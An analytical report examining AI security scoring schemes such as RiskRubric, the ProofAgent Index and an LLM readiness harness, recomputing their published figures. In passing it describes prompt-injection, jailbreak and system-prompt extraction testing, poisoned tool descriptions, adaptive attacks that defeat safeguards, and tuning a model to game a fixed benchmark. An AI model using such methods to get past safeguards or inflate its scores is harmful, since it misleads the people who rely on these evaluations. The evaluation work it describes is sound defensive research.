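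In December 2025, OWASP surveyed its contributors on the relative severity of its ten risk categories. They ranked access-control violations as most severe, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of the agent's goals. Among the worked examples, however, the critical-systems case has the seventh-highest score and the goal-manipulation case has the lowest. The survey therefore offers little support for the scores, although OWASP presents it as an external validation signal. The mismatch does not refute the formula, because the survey covered whole categories and each example covers a single scenario.

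### Decision trees instead of totals

OWASP is also working on a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method developed at the Software Engineering Institute. SSVC uses a decision tree in which each answer determines the next question, and the last answer leads to an action. Stakeholders can have different trees, since a company that writes a patch faces a different decision from one that installs it.

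An invented tree for a finding in an agent might have three questions.

| Can an outsider's text trigger the flaw? | Can the agent then change or send data? | Does a person approve each action? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | not asked | not asked | review at the next release |
| Yes | No | not asked | repair in the next release |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | release only with a repair date |
| Yes | Yes | No | stop the release |

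The finding in the tool-misuse example would stop the release, and requiring human approval would move the finding up one row. The tree uses the answers only as labels, so choosing 0.3 or 0.5 can't affect the decision. It also handles combinations directly, counting autonomy only if the agent can do something harmful with it.

The tree's designer still has to choose a decision for every combination of answers, which takes as much judgement as choosing the weights in a formula. Ten factors with three ratings each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, too many for a committee to discuss one by one, so a practical tree has to leave out most of the factors. Assessors can also disagree about an answer, and in a small tree changing one answer may change whether the system is released.

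OWASP intends SSVC's decision tree to complement AIVSS by turning severity bands into decisions. The security vendor Spektion mentions a calculator that already combines the two. But a tree that begins with the AIVSS band would have the formula's weaknesses too. If nearly every finding in a capable agent is rated critical, nearly all of them would take the same first branch. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool that draws on both methods, lets the assessor mark a factor as "unsure". The AIVSS formula doesn't, so an assessor who doesn't know whether an agent keeps long-term memory still has to enter a number.

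## Grading models from A to F: RiskRubric

RiskRubric, from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, gives each AI model a public grade from A to F. By contrast, AIVSS rates one finding at a time, and OWASP leaves the verdict on a whole agent to a committee. Reavis (2025), the Alliance's chief executive, presents the grade in *RiskRubric* as something security staff can check before developers build a model into a product.

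### What RiskRubric tests

The Alliance announced RiskRubric in August 2025 with ratings of more than 40 models. By the full launch on 18 September, it covered more than 150, according to *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard*. An automated engine tests each model with over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes what each of the six original dimensions covers, and *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) gives their weights and the changes for version 2.

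| Dimension | What RiskRubric examines | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | published data sources, training disclosures, licence | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | variation between repeated answers | 20% | 16% |
| Security | prompt injection, jailbreaks, hostile code | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | requests for personal data, leaks of training data | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | filters against harmful content | 15% | 16% |
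| Reputation | the model's history and improvement | 5% | none |
| Excessive agency | whether the system stays within its scope | none | 16% |

Each dimension combines several indicators. For the direct prompt injection indicator, the engine runs adversarial prompts and keeps transcripts of the cases where the model ignored its restrictions or revealed its system prompt. Reavis points out that a security team can use these transcripts to design better input filters, which a letter grade would not help with.

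The Alliance's descriptions differ on how often it updates the grades. Sima says monthly, but Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) says daily. Gal Moyal of Noma Security, the company whose technology runs the tests, told ReversingLabs that the engine rescans a model whenever a new version comes out and re-evaluates every model monthly. Anyone relying on a grade therefore needs to know which version of the model it covers and when the test took place.

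### From six dimensions to a letter

The percentages suggest that the total is a weighted average. Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) reports that totals in September 2025 ranged from 47 to 94, with a median of 81, and that 54% of models earned an A or a B. The lowest B was therefore probably at or just below 81. Hugging Face puts scores of 50 to 67 in the C and D range.

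Hugging Face suggests that companies could require a minimum total, such as 75, before they buy or deploy a model. Suppose a model scores 40 on security and 90 on the other five dimensions. If the total is a weighted average, its version 1 total is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 = 77.5, so it passes. With the new weights, and a score of 90 for excessive agency, the total rises to 80. Under version 1, a model with 0 for security would still reach 75 if it had full marks on everything else.

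That last case is unlikely, because Hugging Face found that models with strong security almost always did better on safety too. It concludes that protecting a model against attacks also reduces harmful output. This may be true, but RiskRubric tests both dimensions with adversarial prompts, so the similarity of the tests could explain some of the correlation. If so, much the same ability counts towards two dimensions that together carry 40% of the weight in version 1.

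A company can keep high scores from offsetting a low one by setting a minimum for each dimension. John Carberry of the security firm Xcape suggested to ReversingLabs that a company could refuse any model with less than a B on security or privacy. This rule would block the model that scored 40 on security. But the Hugging Face post's author says in a comment that several companies automatically fast-track models that score above a set threshold. If they look only at the total score, that model could go through without anyone examining its security score.

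### What version 2 changes

The first version grades only models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (June 2026) extends the scheme to agents and to MCP servers, the programs that supply agents with tools. Scanners would test agents on complete tasks and would check, for example, whether an attacker can abuse an MCP server's tools and whether its suppliers are trustworthy.

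Catteddu explains that version 2 drops the reputation dimension because it mixed the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. Excessive agency replaces it, with more than three times the weight. Security falls from 25% to 20%, but the new dimension covers closely related risks, and the two together carry 36%. The Alliance also plans to adjust the scoring for each type of system. This makes sense, since an agent that can send money has more ways to cause harm than a model that only writes text, but an agent's 80 may then not be comparable to a model's 80.

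Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) calculates scores from impact, likelihood and attack success rates.

The Alliance planned to launch the new platform in the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026) lists MCP servers but not agents among the new coverage, so grades for agents may come later.

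Several companies will run their own scanners, whereas version 1 relied on a single engine. Each score will have a confidence index based on how many different scanners contributed to it. PointGuard AI, one of the scanner companies, says the assessments can be combined, but neither it nor Catteddu explains what happens when the assessments conflict.

If two scanners score one agent 85 and 55 and another 71 and 69, both agents average 70, and an index that only counts scanners would be the same for both. But the first agent's 30-point gap is a reason to investigate before trusting the average. One scanner may have found a weakness that the other missed, as happened when two firms audited Private Processing. Counting scanners also overstates the evidence if they all use similar attacks, because they are then likely to miss the same weaknesses.

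### Who supplies the grades

Noma led version 1 with the Alliance, and two other security companies, Haize Labs and Harmonic Security, contributed. The first scanners for version 2 come from PointGuard AI, Tumeryk and Deloitte Italy. The Alliance governs the method, but companies that sell AI security products or advice produce the scores.

PointGuard AI sells a gateway that controls which MCP servers a company's agents can use. Its *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers. Two-Thirds Aren’t Safe for Enterprise Use* reports that 67% of the 36,527 servers the company graded earned a D or an F, and then recommends the gateway. The grades are PointGuard AI's own, not RiskRubric's, and are based 50% on security, 30% on signs of good maintenance and 20% on popularity.

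PointGuard AI says a D or an F means serious security flaws, but under its weights, a new server with a perfect security score and nothing on the other two measures would get only 50 out of 100. The company also says a low grade signals exposure to poisoned tool descriptions, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that tells an agent what a tool does. But it describes a method that scans code and reads information about the project, with no stated test of the tool descriptions. The 67% is therefore weak evidence of how many servers are unsafe.

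According to Tarre (2026), in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*, Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the version 2 concept paper, and the company helped develop the scoring method. Tumeryk also has a beta service that offers RiskRubric assessments to AI developers and vendors, among others. It may therefore want to keep those developers as customers, which is a different incentive from that of a company that sells protection and gains when products look dangerous. There is no evidence that either incentive has changed a RiskRubric score.

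The Alliance's case for the scheme is that buyers would otherwise rely on vendors' claims or simply choose the most popular model. CIO Influence carries Sima's description of RiskRubric as transparent and vendor-neutral. Catteddu argues that several independent scanners reduce blind spots, and compares the arrangement to financial auditing. To qualify, a scanner must:

- implement the indicators for at least one type of system
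- keep the raw test results for audit
- declare which version of the method it uses
- disclose when it scores its own company's or an affiliate's product
- give reasonably stable scores when it repeats a test

These rules would help an auditor catch a careless or dishonest scanner. But the disclosure rule, as Catteddu states it, covers only products of the scanner's own company and its affiliates, so a scanner could grade a paying customer's model without disclosing that relationship. The rules also require companies to keep their raw results but not to publish them. In 2025, Sima said that the basic ratings were free to browse and that full test data would be available to enterprise users. Outsiders without that data can't check the grades.

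### What a model's grade says about a product

Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* separates the likelihood of a successful attack from its impact. The likelihood depends on the context, the model and the attacker, while the impact depends mainly on where the application runs and which systems it can reach. Testing the model alone can give some information about the likelihood, but little about the impact.

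Suppose a company uses the same B-rated model in two products, one that summarises public reports and has no tools, and another that reads a user's email and can send messages. The model has the same grade in both, but a prompt injection that works on both could produce a misleading summary in the first and leak private mail in the second.

A model test would also have missed the two conventional software flaws in the attack chain against ChatGPT Agent. A product may, however, limit the damage from a weak model by restricting its tools or filtering its inputs. Reavis recommends using the grades to choose such safeguards, for example by tightening input checks if a model is susceptible to injection. A grade can therefore help developers choose a model or decide to add a safeguard, but the finished product still needs its own audit.

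The security company Adversa AI rates whole agents instead. Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks* gives Comet an overall score of 4.11, based on three measurements:

| Measurement | Comet's score | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | 7.24 out of 10 | ways for hostile input to reach and steer the agent |
| Blast radius | 5.5 out of 10 | what an attacker who controls the agent can reach |
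| Defence controls | 4 out of 15 | protections in the default consumer version |

Adversa AI also warns that Comet reads untrusted content, can access private data and can send data to outside addresses. Together, these capabilities make data theft possible. They come from the product's design, so switching to an A-rated model would not remove them. Someone deciding whether to give Comet access to a mailbox would learn much more from Adversa AI's page than from a model's grade.

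The overall score of 4.11 is less helpful. The page gives no formula for calculating it from the three measurements, and it labels both the score and the defence controls "High". This evidently means high risk, because the text calls the defences near-absent, but a reader who saw only the label could conclude that Comet is well defended.

Adversa AI relies heavily on published research and raises its attack-surface ratings where researchers have demonstrated a complete attack, so two of Comet's ratings are 5 out of 4. Demonstrated attacks are good evidence of weakness, but a product nobody has studied will have none. Adversa AI even cites the Trail of Bits audit in rating Comet's reasoning, although Perplexity says it fixed the problems from that audit before launch. Brave's later attack is a good reason to doubt that Comet had become safe. Still, a competitor that kept its audit private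 would give Adversa AI less to cite.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

In a fixed test, every model receives the same attack prompts, so the tester can compare attack success rates across models and versions. An adaptive attacker reads each refusal, changes the wording or approach, and tries again. In Perplexity's BrowseSafe++ experiments, adapting attacks this way sharply raised their success rate against every model.

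Testers can also measure resistance by how much money it takes to break a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four frontier models' protections against high-risk misuse. The testers needed less than $300 to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only $24 for Grok's weakest area. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks tried, though a better-funded or more skilled attacker might succeed. Buyers can judge from the price how much effort an attack takes, which they can't do from a success rate on 200 prompts.

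A fixed set also becomes easier to pass as developers learn what is in it. Carberry told ReversingLabs that a developer could tune a model for a high score without fixing its underlying flaws. Moyal replied that RiskRubric's engine probes 125 risky behaviours and generates thousands of adversarial prompts for each model, which should make it hard to train a model on the exact questions. But Moyal doesn't say whether the engine adapts to the model's answers by revising attacks that fail.

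Version 2's requirement for stable scores may discourage adaptive testing. An adaptive attack might get through in one run and fail in the next, so a scanner would have to repeat it many times to produce a steady average. Fixed prompts use fewer resources and usually give more consistent results, but a scanner with consistent results can still miss the attacks that matter.

### When scores disagree

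Public scores differ on whether a higher number means a safer model. CalypsoAI's security index ranks GPT-5-nano third, with a score of 86.44. A ranking released through Business Wire gives Llama 3.3 70B a similar score, 86.02, but places it near the bottom because the score measures risk. On RiskRubric, a higher total means a safer model, although Hugging Face calls the totals "risk scores."

The order of the models is more consistent than their scores. Claude and GPT models lead CalypsoAI's index and take the top four places in the Business Wire ranking. They were also the two that held up in FAR.AI's tests. This is some evidence that the scores measure something real, but the lists cover different versions, so we can't tell whether two scorers would disagree on the order of the same two models.

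CalypsoAI's findings and the Business Wire ranking point to different conclusions about model size. CalypsoAI reports that smaller models tend to be more resilient, and the smallest GPT-5 model was the most secure of its family. In the Business Wire ranking, the small Claude 3 Haiku has a risk score of 82.82, far worse than the larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 31.54. Haiku is also an older model, so its size may not be the reason for its worse score.

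Two models can also change places within one set of results. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports these scores from a Stanford safety benchmark, where 1 is the best possible:

| Dimension | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Content safety risks | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Societal risks | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 0.95 | 0.95 |
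| **Average** | **0.93** | **0.90** |

GPT-5's lead comes entirely from system and operational risks. Without that dimension, Claude would have the higher average, 0.93 to 0.91. A company choosing between the two for a children's service might reasonably care most about content safety and pick Claude, despite GPT-5's higher overall average.

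## Scores that can block a release: the ProofAgent Index and the LLM Readiness Harness

A company whose priorities differ from a benchmark's can set its own weights. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) builds such weights into an automatic release check, along with a hard block on policy violations. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes the ProofAgent Index, which combines a geometric mean with a longer list of hard blocks. Both papers report enough results for readers to recalculate many of the scores and see what the weights and blocks changed.

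### Three sets of weights

Maiorano's harness, published in March 2026, runs an application on test cases and gives it a readiness score from 0 to 1. The score's weights depend on whether the company's top priority is cost, risk, or its service-level agreement (SLA), a promise to customers about matters such as speed.

| Dimension | What it measures | Cost-first | Risk-first | SLA-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
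| Workflow | tasks completed correctly | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Policy | answers that break no rule | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Faithfulness | how well the retrieved text supports the answer | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Retrieval | searches that find a relevant passage | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Cost | estimated price of using the model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SLA | response time | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Maiorano tested three OpenAI models on two sets of questions, SciFact for scientific claims and FiQA for finance. The system fetched 3, 5 or 10 passages for each question. With three scenarios and three random samples of 60 questions, there were 162 runs in total. Workflow and policy don't apply to these questions, so the formula divides by the total weight of the other four dimensions. Under SLA-first, response time therefore has 46% of the weight (0.30 / 0.65).

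With five passages and SLA-first weights, gpt-4.1-mini had the highest average score on both sets.

| Model | FiQA | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.808 | 0.811 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.782 | 0.798 |
| gpt-5.2 | 0.710 | 0.798 |

The newest model, gpt-5.2, was by far the slowest, but its speed didn't affect its score. In one pair of SLA-first runs on SciFact, 95% of answers arrived within 2.7 seconds for gpt-4.1 and 8.1 seconds for gpt-5.2, yet gpt-5.2 scored higher, 0.833 against 0.814. Its faithfulness was 0.096 higher, which adds 0.096 × 0.15 / 0.65 = 0.022 to the score, and its slightly higher cost subtracts about 0.003. Together these explain the whole gap of 0.019. The other published scores also match the formula only if both fast and slow runs got full marks for response time, presumably because the time limit was generous.

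Changing a dimension's weight can't change the ranking if every system gets the same score on that dimension. The models also shared the same search results, and the harness estimated almost the same cost for gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, so the ranking of those two depends on faithfulness. The table compares them on one sample of SciFact questions, with ten passages each.

| Scenario | gpt-4.1: faithfulness | Score | gpt-4.1-mini: faithfulness | Score |
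|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-first | 0.676 | 0.557 | 0.707 | 0.564 |
| Risk-first | 0.669 | 0.694 | 0.644 | 0.685 |
| SLA-first | 0.638 | 0.745 | 0.669 | 0.752 |

The leader changes under risk-first because the models' faithfulness varied from run to run, not because of the change in weights. Maiorano ran the models again for each scenario. The model with the higher faithfulness leads every time, and would still lead with another row's weights. On FiQA, with five passages, gpt-4.1-mini was the most faithful model in all three scenarios.

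The weights do change the level of the scores. Between cost-first and SLA-first, gpt-4.1's score rises from 0.557 to 0.745 even though its faithfulness falls, because SLA-first gives the most weight to the dimension where the model gets full marks. A release threshold of 0.7 would block it under the cost-first weights but not under the SLA-first ones. The ten highest scores Maiorano lists for each question set all come from SLA-first runs.

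Fetching ten passages costs more than twice as much as fetching three, so how many the system should fetch also depends on the weights. One of the alternative sets of weights tested, which apparently left out cost, changed the top-scoring run in all six combinations of question set and scenario.

Maiorano also publishes lists that need no weights. They leave out a run only if another run is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. The SciFact list keeps 42 of 81 runs, so someone still has to choose among them.

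### A block on policy violations

The hard block applies when developers change a system. An automatic check compares the new version with the previous one on customer-support and IT tickets, which the system must send to the right queue. One policy rule forbids the assistant from asking for a password. According to Maiorano, a version that violates policy can't pass, however high its score.

To test the check, Maiorano altered the prompt in two ways. The "policy" variant removed important safety constraints, and the "bias" variant shifted how the system routed tickets. The table also includes results for two ordinary versions of the prompt from a separate experiment, averaged over three runs.

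| Prompt | Policy compliance, customer support | Policy compliance, IT | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.7% | 93.3% | used for comparison |
| Bias variant | 88.3% | 91.5% | rejected |
| Policy variant | 0% | 0% | rejected |
| Ordinary version 1 | 97.3% | 95.7% | not reported |
| Ordinary version 2 | 89.0% | 87.5% | not reported |

The policy variant sent 35.0% of customer-support tickets to the right queue, compared with 28.3% for the baseline. It would have ranked higher on routing accuracy alone, but its prompt was unsafe and the block correctly rejected it.

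Taken literally, the rule would also reject the baseline, which broke policy on about 3% of customer-support tickets and 7% of IT tickets. In practice, the check appears to reject a version that does worse than the previous one by more than a set margin, which Maiorano doesn't give. Performance can then decline over several releases, because each version can be slightly worse than the last and still pass.

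Version 2 of the ordinary prompt lowered compliance by about 8 percentage points on both ticket sets, as large a drop as the one seen when the bias variant was rejected on customer-support tickets. Maiorano presents version 2 as faster on both sets and better at routing IT tickets, but doesn't discuss the drop. Nor does he say whether the check would have stopped version 2, which matters because a hard block protects users only if every release candidate has to go through it.

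Comparing a version with the previous one can also miss that both are poor. A simple classifier based on word frequencies sent 50% of customer-support tickets and 88% of IT tickets to the right queue, while gpt-4.1 with version 1 of the prompt averaged 29.5% and 39.3%, respectively.

### When a result is missing

Maiorano's formula leaves out any missing measurement and divides by the total weight of the rest. This is reasonable when a dimension doesn't apply, as with policy in the finance questions, but risky when the dimension applies and nobody measured it, or when somebody left out a bad result.

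On FiQA, for example, gpt-5.2 scored 0.710 with a faithfulness of only 0.387. Without the faithfulness result, its score would be:

(0.710 × 0.65 − 0.387 × 0.15) / 0.50 = 0.807

That nearly ties it with gpt-4.1-mini, the leader at 0.808. Maiorano reports missing measurements beside the score, so a careful reader could notice them, but an automatic threshold would be applied only to the higher score.

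*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which presents a benchmark of how ready online shops are for AI agents, describes other ways to handle incomplete evidence. The readiness checker Ottom counts an unmeasured stage as zero. Another checker, IsAgentReady, shows how many of its core checks it covered. An index of commerce platforms gives its lower tiers no numbers because the evidence wouldn't support any. The paper's own benchmark reports coverage and bounds with each score and gives no rank below a set threshold.

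| Treatment of the missing faithfulness result | Score for gpt-5.2 on FiQA |
|---|---|
| Leave it out and rescale the weights | 0.81 |
| Count it as zero | 0.62 |
| Give the lowest and highest possible scores | 0.62 to 0.85 |
| Measure it | 0.71 |

Counting the missing test as zero is too harsh here, but it removes the incentive to hide a bad result. The bounds most accurately describe what a reader would know. If the release threshold were 0.7, they would also show that the release decision requires the missing test.

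### How the ProofAgent Index works

The ProofAgent Index, from July 2026, scores an agent from 0 to 100 on each of four dimensions. If any dimension lacks enough evidence, the report marks the agent as incomplete and blocks its release by holding its score below the release threshold until somebody supplies the evidence.

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | behaviour under attack and in normal use, including safety, tool use and resistance to manipulation |
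| Context | instructions, reference material, tool descriptions and guardrails |
| Compliance | evidence that the agent meets laws, regulations and company rules |
| Governance | ownership, approval, monitoring, incident response and the ability to undo a release |

The total is a weighted geometric mean, with equal weights unless the user changes them. In Bousetouane's tests, one healthcare agent scored 52.04 for Evaluation, 92 for Context, 92 for Compliance and 93 for Governance. The geometric mean of these scores is 80.00 and the arithmetic mean is 82.26, so using the geometric mean lowers the total by only about two points, even though the agent's behaviour scored far below its paperwork.

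An agent is "ready" with a total of at least 85, "ready with caveats" from 65 up to 85, and "not ready" below 65. The middle band calls for monitoring, restrictions or repairs. If the healthcare agent's other three scores stayed the same and no hard block applied, an Evaluation score of 67 would make it "ready", and it would remain "ready with caveats" with a score as low as 23.

The fourth band, "blocked", is for agents that trigger a hard block. The triggers include:

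- a prohibited use
- a critical safety failure or technical finding
- a breach of the rules for tools
- too much invented information
- missing mandatory compliance evidence
- an unresolved governance finding
- a model too weak for the level of risk

A hard block also caps the total score at 64, just below the threshold for release with caveats. The agent would be blocked even without the cap, but the cap keeps readers who see only the score from thinking the agent passed. An agent that improves from 66 to 90 but still has one blocking finding would show 64 both times, so the report also gives the score before the cap.

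### The validation study

Bousetouane tested whether a low score predicts failure, using 12 configurations of an agent that covered every combination of two domains, three models and two setups. The models were Llama 3 8B (weak), Llama 3.3 70B (middle) and Llama 4 Maverick (strong). The basic setup had vague instructions, few guardrails and incomplete governance information, and the full setup was better in all three respects.

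ProofAgent Harness, the software that computes the index, tested each configuration with traps, situations meant to provoke a failure. It used 25 turns of conversation to compute the score and another 10, with different traps, to determine whether the configuration passed. A configuration failed if it made an error serious enough to block release or exceeded the failure tolerance for its risk level. The columns E, Q, C and G give the scores for Evaluation, Context, Compliance and Governance.

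| Domain | Model | Setup | E | Q | C | G | Total | Band | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | weak | basic | 2 | 28 | 55 | 50 | 19.81 | blocked | fail |
| Healthcare | weak | basic | 3 | 30 | 56 | 51 | 22.52 | blocked | fail |
| Finance | middle | basic | 50 | 38 | 68 | 61 | 52.98 | blocked | fail |
| Healthcare | middle | basic | 51 | 40 | 69 | 62 | 54.35 | blocked | fail |
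| Finance | strong | basic | 51 | 42 | 70 | 63 | 55.44 | blocked | fail |
| Healthcare | strong | basic | 52 | 44 | 71 | 64 | 56.78 | blocked | fail |
| Finance | weak | full | 48 | 78 | 82 | 78 | 69.95 | caveats | fail |
| Healthcare | weak | full | 52.04 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 80.00 | caveats | fail |
| Finance | middle | full | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 80.00 | caveats | pass |
| Healthcare | middle | full | 99 | 88 | 89 | 87 | 90.63 | ready | pass |
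| Finance | strong | full | 99 | 87 | 90 | 88 | 90.88 | ready | pass |
| Healthcare | strong | full | 99 | 89 | 91 | 90 | 92.17 | ready | pass |

All three "ready" configurations passed, and all six blocked ones failed. Two of the three "ready with caveats" configurations also failed, so that band predicted the outcome poorly. A company that released only "ready" configurations would have avoided every failure but would also have held back one that passed.

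The hard blocks made no difference to these release decisions. All six blocked configurations had totals below 57, so the cap of 64 didn't change any total, and they would have been "not ready" anyway. A block could have prevented the two failures involving weak models with the full setup, but none applied to them. One of the listed triggers is a model too weak for the level of risk, and Bousetouane describes the healthcare agent as a case of insufficient capability, but doesn't explain why that trigger didn't block it.

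### Recomputing the comparisons

Bousetouane summarises the result with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen failing configuration scores lower than a randomly chosen passing one, counting ties as half. The AUC is about 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect ordering.

Eight failures and four passes make 32 pairs. In 31 of them, the failing configuration has the lower total, and in the other, both totals are 80.00. Counting the tie as half, the AUC is 31.5 / 32 = 0.98, as reported. The tie comes from rounding. To three decimals, the failing healthcare agent scores 80.002 and the passing finance agent 79.997, so the failing agent ranks higher and the AUC is 31 / 32 = 0.97.

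Bousetouane also reports AUCs for simpler scores, to show that all four dimensions and the cap are useful. Most of these AUCs don't match those in the table of configurations.

| Score | Reported AUC | AUC from the table's values |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation alone | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Context alone | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean of Evaluation and Context | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean of all four | 0.94 | 0.97 |
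| Index without the cap | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Index with the cap | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The discrepancy in the first row is the most important. Every failing configuration has an Evaluation score of 52.04 or less, and every passing one has at least 96, so Evaluation alone separates them perfectly. Adding the other dimensions makes the ordering slightly worse. For example, the healthcare agent with the weak model scores high on Context, Compliance and Governance, which raises it to the same level as an agent that passed.

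The last two rows can't differ either, since the cap changes no total. The published values don't support the reported gain from 0.97 to 0.98. It matches the difference between breaking the tie and leaving it, but only because of rounding. The other figures may come from an earlier version of the data. There appears to be no correction or published reply.

The score of 52.04 is unusual because the other 47 dimension scores in the table are whole numbers, and Bousetouane doesn't explain the decimals. If it were 52, the total would be 79.99, just below the passing agent's 80.00, and the index would have an AUC of 1. Either way, the difference between the two agents' totals is too small to be meaningful. On its page for an earlier version of the software, ProofAgent tells users to expect scores to vary by about 0.5 out of 10 when an Anthropic model is the judge. If Evaluation varied by the equivalent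 5 points out of 100, the healthcare agent's total could be anywhere from 78.0 to 81.9.

These results contradict Bousetouane's claim that the combined score predicted failure better than the behavioural tests alone. They don't show that context and governance are unimportant. The agent works with its instructions and guardrails during the test, so evaluation already reflects much of the context.

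### Why the later test was easy to predict

A larger experiment with the same 12 configurations helps explain why Evaluation did so well. Bousetouane ran 10,000 turns and counted defects, such as unsafe answers, misuse of tools and invented facts.

| Model | Basic setup: turns with a defect | Basic setup: Evaluation score | Full setup: turns with a defect | Full setup: Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
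| Weak | 98.4% | 2–3 | 52.1% | 48–52 |
| Middle | 49.8% | 50–51 | 0.5% | 96–99 |
| Strong | 49.0% | 51–52 | 0.8% | 99 |

The Evaluation score is close to 100 minus the percentage of turns with a defect. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of a defect on each turn, its chance of completing ten turns without one is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With a 1% chance per turn, that rises to about 90%. Whether an agent fails also depends on how many defects the failure tolerance allows, but failure is very likely at an Evaluation score of about 50 and unlikely at about 99.

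The table is good evidence for another of Bousetouane's points, that a stronger model doesn't make up for a poor setup. The middle model with the full setup had far fewer defects than the strong model with the basic one. The weak model still failed on about half its turns with the full setup, but one of those two configurations scored only five points below "ready". The traps are meant to cause failures, so these rates don't predict how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

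The 25 turns that produced the score and the 10 that decided the outcome used different traps, which guards against an agent passing because it had seen the questions. But ProofAgent Harness supplied both sets, and the same kind of judge scored them. The main judge was a small language model on a local computer, with a larger model as a fallback. If the judge wrongly treats safe refusals as defects, it can lower the score and also cause the later failure, which makes the score look more accurate. Bousetouane says users should report how often the fallback was used, but gives no figure for this study and doesn't describe a check of the outcomes by human experts.

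The design also makes it impossible to tell which part of the setup mattered, because the full setup improved instructions, guardrails, tool descriptions and governance evidence together. No configuration combined good context with poor governance, or the reverse. The instructions and guardrails probably caused most of the difference, since a document that names the agent's owner doesn't change what the agent writes.

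Comparing configurations across setups also raises the AUC. All six configurations with the basic setup failed, and all four that passed had the full setup, so 24 of the 32 pass-fail pairs compare one setup with the other. Among the eight pairs within the full setup, the index orders seven correctly and ties one, for an AUC of 0.94, or 0.88 if the index scores aren't rounded. All 12 outcomes can be predicted without a score, because a configuration passed only when it had the full setup and didn't use the weak model, and both facts were known before any test.

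A minimum Evaluation score, such as 70, would have blocked both failing agents in the "caveats" band and let all four passing agents through. But with so few configurations, many other cut-offs would have worked equally well. A rule chosen after seeing the outcomes also needs testing on new agents.

Bousetouane discloses in the paper that he is affiliated with ProofAI LLC and ProofAgent.ai, which develop the index and the software. The affiliation is another reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't explain the discrepancies. The software is open source, so another team could compute the index for new agents and use human testers or a different set of attacks to determine which ones fail.

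## What older security scores predicted: OpenSSF Scorecard and company ratings

Bousetouane's validation study compared ProofAgent Index scores with further simulated conversations, not with incidents after release. A score has predictive validity if it forecasts a later, independently recorded outcome, such as a breach. AI readiness scores are too new to have much outcome data, but researchers have compared older scores for software projects and companies with reported vulnerabilities, breaches and insurance claims.

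### How OpenSSF Scorecard builds a score

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, introduced Scorecard in November 2020, according to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026). The program runs about 18 checks on a project's public code repository and scores each from 0 to 10. OpenSSF weights each check by the risk it addresses.

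| Risk level | Weight | Examples of what the checks look for |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | no dangerous patterns in automated workflows |
| High | 7.5 | code review, recent maintenance, no unfixed vulnerabilities |
| Medium | 5 | a published security policy, use of static analysis |
| Low | 2.5 | a licence, a best-practices badge |

Scorecard's total is the weighted average of the scores from checks that gave a result. In OpenSSF's sample report, 13 checks gave a result, and their weights add up to 77.5. The weighted scores add up to 415, so the total should be 415 / 77.5 = 5.4. The sample shows 7.9, perhaps because it comes from a version with different rules.

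The sample project has no known unfixed vulnerabilities, so it scores 10 on that check. If it had ten or more, it would score 0 and its total would fall by 75 / 77.5 = 0.97 points. It could make up the whole loss by publishing a security policy, which would add 0.65 points, and getting full marks for a best-practices badge, which would add 0.32. OpenSSF warns that an aggregate score "tells you nothing about what individual behaviors a repository is or is not doing" and suggests that users with a specific requirement check for it directly.

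### Why higher scores went with more vulnerabilities

In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) tested whether high-scoring projects have fewer reported vulnerabilities. They had Scorecard results for 958,547 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code. Two public databases listed vulnerabilities for 2,422 of these packages, about one in 400, and the researchers analysed only those.

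Four statistical models used the results of individual checks to predict how many vulnerabilities a package had. The best model explained 12% of the variation (R²), and the worst did slightly worse than guessing the average for every package. A fifth model used only the total score, which explained 4% of the variation. Each additional point was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, the opposite of what the researchers expected. That is a sizeable difference, since packages averaged about two vulnerabilities, but the score is a poor predictor of the number in any one package.

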